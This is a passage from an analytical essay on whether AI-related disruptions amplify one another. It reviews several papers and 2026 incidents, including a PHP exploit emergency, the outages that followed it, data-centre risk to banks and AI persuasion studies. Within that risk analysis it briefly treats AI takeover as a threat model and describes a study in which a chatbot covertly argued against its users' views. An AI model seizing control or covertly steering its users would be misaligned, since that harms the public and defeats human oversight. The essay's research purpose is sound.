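MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade, and Bales's model might still apply to change that fast. The model assumes change that people can follow, which Bales contrasts with radical change over "weeks, days, or even hours". The pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect falls between the two. Bales also notes that even if his assumptions hold only briefly, getting through that period well could be important.

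If change came much faster, some parts of the argument would become stronger and others would stop mattering:

| Part of the argument | Effect of change too fast for people to follow |
|---|---|
| Exhausted capacity | Stronger, because demands grow faster than governments can train people to meet them |
| Degraded information | Mixed, because confusion would grow quickly but distrust usually builds over years |
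| Broken social contract | Weaker, because frustrated groups need time to form and organise |
| Insulated elites | Less relevant, because even leaders who wanted to act would have little time |
| Concentration of power | More likely, but a big enough lead in AI could be decisive without help from other harms |
| Systemic loss of control | More likely, because waiting for a human decision would cost more |
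| AI takeover | More likely, but a healthy society might also fail to stop it |

Faster change therefore makes catastrophe more likely, but it also makes a polycrisis less necessary to explain it. If an AI could take control of the world in a week, how well courts and newspapers had worked beforehand would make little difference. Bales's model matters most at intermediate speeds, where change is fast enough to strain institutions but slow enough that strong ones could still prevent catastrophe.

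### A scenario for 2040

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar idea from discussions of existential risk from AI, which often separate superintelligence from "social" harms such as surveillance and misinformation. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she argues that these social harms could also end in existential catastrophe. She calls the usual view, in which an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, the decisive hypothesis. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

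Kasirzadeh's account closely resembles synchronous failure, in which stresses build slowly and a trigger sets off a crisis that spreads. She describes disruptions that spread through particular parts of the economy, politics and the armed forces, and then strengthen one another where those parts connect. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

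She illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. By then AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese one. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Earlier disinformation deepens the divisions and hampers efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

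Several links in the story are specific enough to investigate, such as whether distrust slows recovery from blackouts. But the trigger doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Kasirzadeh argues that a fragile society could collapse after a "modest perturbation", but the story's trigger is a set of simultaneous attacks on the power grids of three continents, which might devastate a healthy society too. To show that accumulated damage matters, the story would need a small shock that brings down the weakened world, and a reason to think today's world would survive it.

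It also doesn't establish that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the world is now far more connected, as the rapid spread of Covid showed. Covid is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but most economies were growing again within a year or two, so it doesn't show that a global crisis would be irreversible.

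Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity makes her model more realistic, and she calls for computer simulations and systems to monitor the disruptions. She leaves open how to identify the critical thresholds and how to calculate the combined risk. Until somebody works these out, a government that adopted her hypothesis would not know how close it was to collapse.

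The distinction between the two hypotheses is still useful for policy. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do. Policymakers who worried only about superintelligence might never build that network.

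Bales regards Kasirzadeh's work as complementary to his own, which he describes as more concrete than her systems analysis and more general than her story. He is right about the main difference, since Kasirzadeh says that disruptions reduce resilience and Bales explains how they might.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of accumulation on a much smaller scale, to risks that build up through repetition and feedback as one person keeps talking to an AI system. This could explain how a single harm grows unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the harm makes a different one worse.

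### Loops that drive the race

Kyle Kilian, a researcher at the Transformative Futures Institute, is more interested in what pushes people towards dangerous uses of AI. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) calls these pressures structural risk and divides them into three categories. In the first, a social condition leads to a harm from AI, as when competition pushes a company to release a model it hasn't tested properly. In the second, AI changes a social condition, for example by making hidden nuclear weapons easier to find, which weakens deterrence. In the third, AI and social conditions affect each other in a feedback loop.

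Harms from AI could make one another worse through feedback loops. In one, people lose trust in what they read, which makes disinformation campaigns easier. Governments respond with AI-generated messages of their own, which damage trust further. In another, China removes barriers between civilian and military research, and the United States responds by restricting China's access to advanced chips. China then speeds up its own chipmaking, and both countries have more reason to hurry.

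Unlike a list of risks, each loop describes how one step leads to the next. But Kilian shows only that the links are plausible and doesn't estimate their strength. One link in the chip example may also work the other way, because restrictions could slow Chinese AI for years even while they encourage China to build its own industry. Whether they speed up the race overall depends on which effect is larger.

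Kilian proposes an index that would track how fast AI is spreading, how deeply companies and armies have integrated it, how well governments regulate it and how dependent people have become on it. He also proposes simulations in which companies, states and individuals react to one another. He describes how both might work but reports no results from either. The index would mostly measure how exposed a country is to AI. To detect amplification, researchers would also have to check whether one harm does more damage where another is already under way.

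### AI with biology, cyber and nuclear risk

*Converging Risks* (2026), from the think tank the Federation of American Scientists, draws on workshops with more than 300 participants. Its summary states that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". The analysis supports the claims about speed and scale better than the claim about interaction.

It uses a standard formula from national security, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. If AI raised each of the three by 50%, risk would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times as high. This is a kind of amplification within a single risk, and the formula has no term for the effect of a cyberattack on a pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists also warns against taking the formula literally, because its three parts affect one another. For instance, attackers change their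 plans when defences improve.

Most of the worst cases it describes pair AI with a single danger:

- **Biology.** AI could help people choose and modify a pathogen, and shorten the time available to detect and respond to an outbreak. Laboratory skill and access to materials remain serious obstacles.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons.** AI is unlikely to help terrorists build an advanced nuclear weapon soon, but it could help them plan an attack with a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material.
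- **Cyber.** AI could find weaknesses in power grids, banks and hospitals, and adapt as defenders respond. When Bales finished his paper in February 2025, he called language models' hacking skills rudimentary. By November Anthropic had reported a spying campaign that AI had orchestrated.

These pairs show how AI might worsen each danger, but not how the dangers might worsen one another. The cyber case comes closest to showing this, because a power failure can cut off communications and weaken an army's readiness.

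The analysis of nuclear stability is much better, because it describes how trouble in one area could become a crisis in another. It identifies four mechanisms: officials misread events, they have less time to decide, conflict spreads from one domain to another, and some actions can't be undone. Suppose two nuclear powers are in a tense standoff and a cyberattack disables one side's warning sensors. Its officials can't tell whether the sensors have malfunctioned or an enemy has disabled them to prepare for a strike. AI systems on both sides produce assessments within seconds, and each government fears that waiting will make it look weak or let its rival strike first. One government bombs a command post that controls both its rival's conventional and nuclear forces, and the rival concludes that its nuclear weapons are the real target.

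In this sequence the cyberattack makes the nuclear crisis worse through steps that an analyst can trace, and preventing the attack would leave a milder standoff. The sequence doesn't require the social contract to fail first, or any AI to act on its own. It is narrower than Bales's mechanism, since it applies to a few governments during a few tense hours and explains little about unemployment or disinformation in ordinary times.

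Most of the evidence for this predates modern AI. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack that wasn't happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. The case shows that warning systems can be badly wrong and that human doubt can prevent a disaster, but not how often an officer would overrule a modern AI system. The Federation of American Scientists expects some operators to trust such systems too much, especially under time pressure, and others to ignore them after earlier mistakes. Because there is little operational experience, it recommends war games to find out how people would behave.

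## Have AI-driven disruptions interacted so far?

A few of the disruptions that AI helped cause in 2026 set off others, but nobody has shown that any two of them made each other worse. In the clearest chain of events, security researchers used AI to turn flaws in the programming language PHP into working attacks, and a US spy agency ended up struggling for three days to use its internal network. The evidence is weaker for the links that worry people more, such as those between data centres and banks or between lost jobs and political unrest.

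### The PHP emergency

PHP runs about 70% of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a security start-up called Calif used AI to help build attacks that worked, allowing an attacker to run code on a vulnerable server without logging in.

PHP's maintainers planned a coordinated announcement, but details leaked first, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). The maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* says that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to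 their sites.

The feared wave of attacks did not come. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. Four days later, Whittaker concluded that site owners had largely escaped it. Some organisations may still have been harmed without this becoming public, since the security firm WatchTowr saw attempts against both flaws but could not say how many had succeeded.

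If the attacks had spread, they would have been a common trigger acting on a shared weakness, like a malicious instruction disabling a hospital and a bank that both use the same flawed AI model. But the episode was a near miss, which Homer-Dixon and colleagues do not count as a crisis.

The emergency did use up operators' time. InfoQ describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. This is a small example of the exhaustion Bales describes, because the same staff would have had to handle any other security incident that day. But showing amplification would require evidence of another incident that went worse because they were busy, and none of the reports mentions one.

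OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). If Whittaker is right that people already knew about the bugs, AI added a way to exploit them. Attackers might have worked this out themselves a few years later, so AI may have made the emergency happen sooner and given defenders a head start. But AI could do the same with many other old flaws. Ten emergencies that would have been spread over ten years might then happen in a single year, and the same few engineers would have to deal with all of them.

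### Seven outages in seven days

Three weeks later, a string of well-known organisations had technical failures. The table lists the causes that the organisations or officials have named. Most are taken from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026).

| Date in November | Organisation | What went wrong | Stated cause |
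|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft | Email and other office services failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix from July |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights across the US could not depart for more than four hours | A badly installed router and a flawed fibre-optic line |
| 16 | United Airlines | Flights left late | A system outage, with no further detail |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments arrived late | A software bug |
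| 17 | Apple | The App Store and other services failed | An internal update |
| 17 | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | A technical issue |
| 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages failed | Security patches for PHP |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused any of them. Whether seven in a week is too many for chance depends on how common such failures are. If they happen at random and average one a week, the chance that a year contains a calendar week with seven or more is about 0.4%. If they average two a week, the chance is 21%. Reporters were probably also looking harder for failures by the end of the week, since trouble signing in to a hotel app seldom makes national news.

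The FAA's failure had ordinary causes, although those involved disagree about who is to blame. The agency's head blamed a bad installation combined with a flaw in the line (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) gives two other accounts. The contractor, L3Harris, says that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre made this worse. The manufacturer says its router worked as the installer had set it up. Whoever is right, roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds overwhelmed old equipment, and the problem spread to 17 of the agency's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic.

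None of these explanations involves AI. Hanson also mentions a precedent from 2009, when an FAA outage delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced the outage to a router misconfigured by a technician who worked for one of the two companies that later merged to form L3Harris.

Microsoft's outage was a cascade inside one company's network. A defect introduced in July had no noticeable effect until November, when Microsoft's workplace chat service, Teams, switched to backup systems while the servers that route traffic were 14% short of capacity. More than 80% of the affected servers then went down, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). The outage reached 74 countries, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026).

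Microsoft said that neither AI nor AI agents had caused the failure, but it did not say what the July fix was for. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model had discovered thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system, so Microsoft could have been closing a security hole that AI had found. This is speculation, though, and many network fixes have nothing to do with security.

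### From PHP to the NSA

The NSA's outage differs because officials have linked it to the PHP emergency. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching. Multiple sources gave CBS News the same explanation in *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the disruption lasted three days, and cites sources who said it had not harmed the intelligence operations they knew about.

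This is a one-way knock-on effect. AI helped researchers build an attack, the attack made a patch urgent, and the patch broke a network. It also meets the test for amplification reasonably well, because the agency would have had no such patch to install that week without the PHP emergency.

There are two reasons for caution. The NSA said the network had failed during "scheduled routine maintenance", so the agency might have been installing something that day anyway. The failure also came 27 days after the fixes appeared. If the agency had been rushing, we might have expected the damage in October. A large classified network may take weeks to patch, but in that case the failure was due more to the number of systems that needed patching than to the speed of the work.

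Administration officials also deny that the NSA's trouble had anything to do with the other outages, and the stated causes support them. At least four of the seven failures were alike, though, in that each followed a deliberate change to a system: a fix, a new router, an update or a patch. If AI leads organisations to change their systems more often, whether to close security holes or because AI writes code so quickly, failures of this kind should become more common. Francis (2026) reports in *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* that Clayton expects more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service".

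A second knock-on effect went the other way, from an outage to an attack. Phishers, who trick people into revealing passwords, were quick to exploit Microsoft's long outage, according to a headline beside iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Someone locked out of their email is more likely to trust a message that offers to restore it.

In principle the two effects could form a loop, in which the threat of attack leads to hasty patches, the patches cause outages and the outages help attackers. Patches can also help attackers directly. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to study security patches and work out which flaws the patches fixed, so an organisation that delays installing a patch becomes easier to attack. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at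 exploiting bugs than at fixing them. If so, defenders have to risk either an outage from a hasty patch or an attack while they wait.

There is some evidence for each step in that loop, but the steps happened in different places. The NSA's patch did not help anyone phish Microsoft's customers, and nothing connects the phishing to a later patch. In November, reporters learned of a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. Nobody has publicly said who was responsible or linked the attack to the outages.

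### Data centres, power grids and banks

Data centres could spread more serious trouble between systems, because they use a great deal of electricity and banks depend on them. In November the International Energy Agency projected that, under governments' stated policies, data centres' electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's report on the projection.

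In *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions*, a Cascade Institute report, Collins (2026) describes how data centre outages could affect Canadian banks and insurers. These institutions run most of their AI on computers owned by a few American companies, so one long outage could disrupt several of these institutions at once. Diesel generators can keep a data centre running for hours, but a major grid failure could last days or weeks.

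The same institutions are also invested in AI. AI infrastructure may cost between three and five trillion US dollars to build, much of it borrowed, and seven technology companies make up over 30% of the value of the S&P 500 index of American shares. A grid failure could therefore both stop a Canadian pension fund's software and lower the price of the shares it owns.

Collins illustrates this with an imagined drought. Data centres run short of cooling water just as air conditioners strain the grid, and services that banks rely on begin to fail. The drought draws attention to how much water and power AI uses, so governments impose restrictions. Investors then lower their forecasts for data centres, and share prices fall well beyond the technology industry. Most of the links are common stresses or one-way effects. For example, the drought affects both water and power, and the fall in share prices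 doesn't make the drought worse.

The scenario is plausible, but Collins goes beyond his evidence when he writes that interactions like these produce outcomes more severe than any single risk would. He gives no example of the whole sequence happening. His report also contains evidence of dampening. One study he cites found that local opposition had blocked or stalled at least $156 billion worth of American data-centre projects in 2025. Each abandoned project eases the strain on the grid, but it may also add to the strain on finance if its lenders lose money.

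Grid capacity limits how much strain data centres can add. The International Energy Agency says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and that some will never be built. Data centres cannot cause blackouts without a grid connection, so the shortage of connections acts as negative feedback. This feedback is cruder than planning, and it may fail if a grid operator connects too many customers and discovers the problem during a heatwave.

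The best evidence that damage can spread from data centres to banks comes from Iranian drone strikes on data centres in the United Arab Emirates in early March 2026. Collins reports that the strikes disrupted banking, payments and business software in the region. AI did not cause the strikes, and banks had moved much of their computing to data centres before the AI boom. But a grid failure that outlasted the data centres' backup generators might disrupt banks in the same way.

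### Missing jobs and political stability

Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* reported in November that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The figure comes from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

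The timing makes it unlikely that AI explains the whole gap. April 2023 was about five months after ChatGPT launched, when AI could do little office work unaided. American interest rates had also recently risen sharply, and some companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Overhiring could explain a fall back to the old trend, but not a fall 1.5 million below it.

The evidence for an effect on young workers is better. Collins cites a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers allowed for shocks to particular firms, so a bad year at one large employer should not explain the decline. Collins reports no significant link between exposure to AI and employment across the whole economy.

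Missing jobs would lead to a polycrisis only if the loss of work also weakened politics or the state. Under the Cascade Institute's classification, this would be an economic stress adding to a political one or, if the jobs disappeared suddenly, one crisis triggering another. Collins says that displacement could fuel populist movements and make politics more volatile, but he cites no study that measures this for AI. The Burning Glass figures don't cover protests, votes or how well governments work.

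The closest evidence concerns an older technology, industrial robots. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found in 2021 that western Europeans whose work was more vulnerable to these robots were more likely to support the radical right. This connects automation to politics, but voting for a different party is not unrest, and a state can function well even when half the country dislikes its government.

The missing jobs fit Turchin's theory of instability better than factory closures would. The theory depends on people who expected to join the elite and could not, and many of the workers who were never hired are probably graduates who had hoped for professional careers. But the pressure Turchin describes builds over many years. People who were never hired also have no former workplace or union through which to organise, so their anger might take longer to appear than that of workers at a plant that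 closes.

There has been little visible effect on the state's capacity so far. Total American employment rose by about 3.7 million over the period, counting both the white-collar losses and the gains elsewhere. The shift may have reduced tax revenue a little, because office jobs tend to pay more. Mass unemployment would leave a government with far less money to deal with a cyberattack or a pandemic, but it has not happened yet.

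### Persuasion and trust

AI is now very good at changing people's minds when they agree to talk to it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

AI has been much less persuasive when it argues in secret. In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reported an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points.

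This eases the fear that a company or government could quietly steer the public through an everyday assistant. It is less reassuring about open persuasion, although that needs a willing audience. If one person in 20 had a conversation that moved them by 21 points, the population average would move by about 1 point, the same as if everyone had used the covert chatbot for eight weeks. How much AI shifts public opinion may therefore depend more on who chooses to argue with it than on how good its arguments are.

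Neither result tests Bales's concern that false information and distrust would weaken the response to other crises. Someone can change her mind about an economic policy and still follow a doctor's advice in an epidemic. Propaganda can also make people suspicious of everything they read without changing anyone's opinion.

The few observed knock-on effects are in finance, where false information has moved markets. Collins notes that a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a dip in the stock market in 2023. He also cites a study of cases in which AI-generated content, combined with automated trading, moved the shares of individual companies by 3% to 7% before any person could check it. The Pentagon dip was brief because the truth was easy to establish. A false rumour that a bank is insolvent would be more dangerous, because depositors who believed it could make the bank insolvent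 by withdrawing their money.

The Associated Press reported conspiracy theories on social media about the November outages. Technical failures could plausibly affect trust in this way, but nobody seems to have measured whether the theories changed what people believed or made any of the outages harder to fix.

### Coincidence, knock-on or loop?

These disruptions occurred close together and had a few one-way knock-on effects, but there is no established case of them amplifying each other. AI accounts for only part of this clustering. It was clearly involved in the PHP emergency, and therefore in the NSA's outage, but the other November failures had causes that would have been familiar twenty years ago.

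The lack of loops is weak evidence about what would happen in worse years, because none of these systems was close to overload for long. In the queue model, extra strain does far more harm to a team that is already near its limit. We would expect mild interactions in 2026 whether or not Bales's argument is right. To test the argument, researchers need to know how busy the people responding were.

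Finding links in both directions would not settle the matter either, because a loop can be too weak to matter. Suppose each attack causes *a* outages on average, through hasty patches, and each outage leads to *b* further attacks. If *ab* is below 1, one initial attack eventually produces this many attacks in total:

1 / (1 − ab)

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, the total is 1.06, so the loop adds only 6%. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the total is about 3.6. In both cases a newspaper could truthfully report that attacks and outages cause each other, so readers couldn't tell from such a report how much the loop adds.

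Researchers could estimate *a* by comparing organisations that had to install the PHP fixes with similar ones that did not. Suppose 2% of each group had a serious outage in the month before the fixes, and 5% of the first group and 3% of the second had one in the month after. The second group's one-point rise would reflect other causes, so the fixes would account for about two points of the first group's three-point rise. To estimate *b*, researchers would need to compare attacks on organisations that had just had an outage with attacks on similar ones that had not.

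The other possible links need different data:

| Possible link | What to compare | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes outages by exposing old flaws | Failure rates after urgent and routine patches, with a record of whether AI found the flaw | Urgent patches fail no more often, and are not becoming more common |
| Grid failures spread to banks | Payment failures before, during and after power cuts at the data centres that banks use | Banks switch to other sites and customers notice nothing |
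| Lost white-collar jobs weaken politics | Protests and public services in places where hiring fell because of AI, and in similar places where it did not | Both kinds of place change in the same way |
| AI propaganda weakens the response to emergencies | Whether people at random exposed to it are less likely to follow a later official warning | Opinions shift but people still follow the warning |

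Some of this information is hard to get because it is held by the companies whose systems failed. They have reason to describe an outage as an isolated mistake, and L3Harris and the router's manufacturer have each said the fault lay elsewhere. In 2009 an inspector general with no commercial interest in the router established what had gone wrong. A similarly independent investigator could ask all seven organisations what they had changed before their systems failed, why they had changed it and whether AI had found the flaw they were trying to fix.

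## What if AI strengthens the response as well as the strain?

AI can help people cope with crises as well as cause them. On 22 October 2026, the day after PHP's maintainers released their emergency fixes, Anthropic announced that it had used AI to prove that some widely used software could not crash in certain ways. Neither the polycrisis framework nor the synchronous failure model directly covers a stress that also adds to people's capacity to cope. Both treat that capacity as limited, and Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect complexity to erode it. If AI adds as much to capacity as to strain, the outcome depends mostly on how long the help takes to arrive.

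### The race between problems and ideas

Homer-Dixon described this kind of race long before he co-wrote "Synchronous Failure". His book *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000) asks whether people can find solutions as fast as they create problems. By ingenuity he means practical ideas. In *Ingenuity Theory*, a lecture to the Royal Society in London, he compares them to recipes, since they tell people how to arrange things, or one another, to get the result they want. Technical ingenuity produces laptops and drought-resistant crops, while social ingenuity produces courts, markets and parliaments. He considers social ingenuity more important, because inventors need markets that reward them for taking risks.

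A society's requirement for ingenuity is the amount it needs to maintain a given standard of living, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2000) summary of a talk. The requirement rises as technology improves. Drivers no longer crank their engines by hand, but when a computer-controlled engine fails, most of them need a mechanic, who may need another specialist. The supply of ingenuity rises too, because growing cities, cheap travel and fast communication help ideas spread. A gap opens when the requirement rises faster than the supply.

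Homer-Dixon thinks this happens often, partly because the supply comes late. Experts in the 1950s expected commercial fusion power by the end of the century, but when he gave his lecture it still seemed fifty years away. Politics adds to the delay. In Penguin Random House's *Author Q&A*, he says that leaders are probably as able as their predecessors but face harder problems, along with lobbyists who flood their offices with faxes and emails. In the book, he also warns of a downward spiral in which a society that falls behind grows poorer and more violent, so people and money leave and it falls further behind.

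Some economists, such as Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse, trusted markets to keep the supply of ideas in line with demand, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Ingenuity Gap*. Oil supports their view, since high prices encouraged the fracking that Homer-Dixon and colleagues underestimated. But that took years, and markets seldom reward anyone for designing a better emergency agency. Neither side can settle the matter with numbers. Homer-Dixon said in an earlier article on the same idea that he had no precise measures of ingenuity, so a shortage is hard to detect until something goes wrong.

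Gerrie (2005), in *Are We Running Out of Ingenuity?*, identifies the theory's core claim as the idea that complexity itself makes the right ideas harder to find. If the problem is that modern systems are too complicated for human brains, AI might relieve it directly. In an interview for the Canada School of Public Service, *Reflections by Thomas Homer-Dixon* (2026), Homer-Dixon says that AI may close some of the gap but that he is "not terribly optimistic". He reasons that people are good at making phones but bad at solving problems that require large groups to cooperate, and that AI learns from what people already know.

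That reasoning is too hasty, because AI has produced proofs that nobody had written before. But a computer can check a proof, while the only sure way to check a new kind of climate treaty is to try it. Many social problems also already have recipes. Economists have recommended carbon taxes for decades, and new designs would not win over voters who object to paying them.

### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a system starts with a ratio of stress to coping capacity of *r*, and overload begins when the ratio passes 1. Stress then starts to double every *T* months. Capacity stays the same for *L* months, while people buy, test and learn to use new tools, and after that it doubles just as fast as stress. The ratio climbs during the delay and then stays at:

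r × 2^(L/T)

With a starting ratio of 0.5, it settles at these levels:

| Stress doubles every | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.6 months | 0.9 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

A system that starts at half its capacity can tolerate a response delay of up to one doubling time of the stress on it. With a six-month delay, it copes when stress doubles once a year but becomes overloaded when stress doubles every 3.6 months, which is about as fast as METR's measure of AI capability has grown. This happens even though the people running the system respond just as quickly in both cases, because the delay it can tolerate shrinks as AI speeds up.

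The response can also grow faster than the stress and still come too late. Suppose that stress doubles every 3.6 months and that, after the six-month delay, capacity doubles every 3 months. The system is overloaded by the fourth month and stays overloaded until the eighteenth.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the ratio for a real institution, and stress does not necessarily rise with AI capability. Some stresses may run out. If AI finds the flaws in an old program and engineers fix them, later models will have fewer left to find. A single ratio also hides differences between kinds of capacity. For example, making software safer does not free up hospital beds.

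### Where AI has raised capacity

In software security, AI already helps both sides. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. It also reports that Claude, the company's own AI, proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Engineers usually look for crashes by feeding a program many odd inputs, but they can miss the input that causes one. A formal proof covers every input within its stated limits. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for the core of a single operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

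EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the proofs, which cover 239 places where testers feed data into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. A program proven not to crash could still leak a password. Within those limits, a proof gives protection that a patch can't, because even an attacker with a stronger AI can't find a flaw that doesn't exist. So defenders don't have to keep improving forever, as they would in the lag model.

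AI may also shorten the delay by giving earlier warning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate contest on questions from May to August 2026. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025. But questions in such contests typically concern the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so a good score is weak evidence that AI could foresee an unprecedented crisis.

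Better weather forecasts do more for people's safety. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. This gives people in a storm's path an extra day to board up their windows or leave.

The US National Hurricane Center ranks the AI model among its best tools. Yet Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) found that, up to 6 September, it had predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately than the centre's official forecasts. The forecasters had these better predictions but did not fully rely on them. Their caution was probably sensible, given the tool's short record, but it is also the kind of delay the theoretical model describes.

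### Who gets the help first

Financial supervisors are further behind. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reported by Global News, found that financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of the authorities that supervise them. Only 24% of those authorities collected data on firms' use of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

New rules also take time. Canada's banking regulator published a guideline on the risks of AI and other models in September 2025, and Collins says banks must follow it from May 2027. The 20 months' notice lets them prepare, but a technology that doubles every 3.6 months would double five or six times in that period.

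AI use varies widely among ordinary firms. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites census figures in which a quarter of American businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. A firm that doesn't use AI has no AI of its own to fail, and its staff are less likely to lose their jobs to AI soon. But it is no safer from criminals who use AI.

An average delay can hide a hospital that adapts too slowly. Imagine a rich hospital and a poor one that both start at a ratio of 0.5 and face a stress that doubles every 3.6 months. The rich hospital adapts in one month and the poor one in 11, so their average delay is six months. The rich hospital settles at 0.6, while the poor one would reach 4.2 if it had not collapsed long before. Homer-Dixon describes the same divide between countries in his lecture. Rich countries respond to heat and drought by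 buying air conditioners and building dams, while very poor ones fall further behind.

Developers can also give defenders access first. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of Mythos, its bug-finding model. Collins reports that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve then held an urgent meeting with the heads of banks to make sure they were taking precautions. If defenders get such a model *D* months before attackers do, the delay in the formula falls from *L* to *L* − *D*. With a six-month delay and stress doubling every 3.6 months, a three-month head start lowers the final ratio from 1.6 to 0.9.

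The head start lasts only until attackers steal the model or another developer releases an equally capable one. It also helps only the organisations that get early access, and a large bank is more likely to get it than a small hospital.

### Buffers, firebreaks and slack

Lawrence and colleagues advise policymakers to study how crises interact, change the structure of systems instead of only reacting to events, and act where a small effort can have a large effect. Their examples come mostly from finance, food and disease, but the advice also applies to AI.

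Governments usually assign each threat to a separate agency, so one agency can make another's problem worse. For instance, an agency that orders urgent security patches may cause outages that another agency has to handle. Collins likewise urges financial institutions to map how their AI risks interact, and to test how their loans to data centres would perform in a crash.

AI forecasters could help with the mapping, because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. A government could ask how likely a bank run is if a major power grid fails, and how likely it is if the grid stays up. But a difference between the two answers might reflect a common cause, such as a war that threatens both the grid and the banks. And nobody can check the forecast for a grid failure unless the grid fails.

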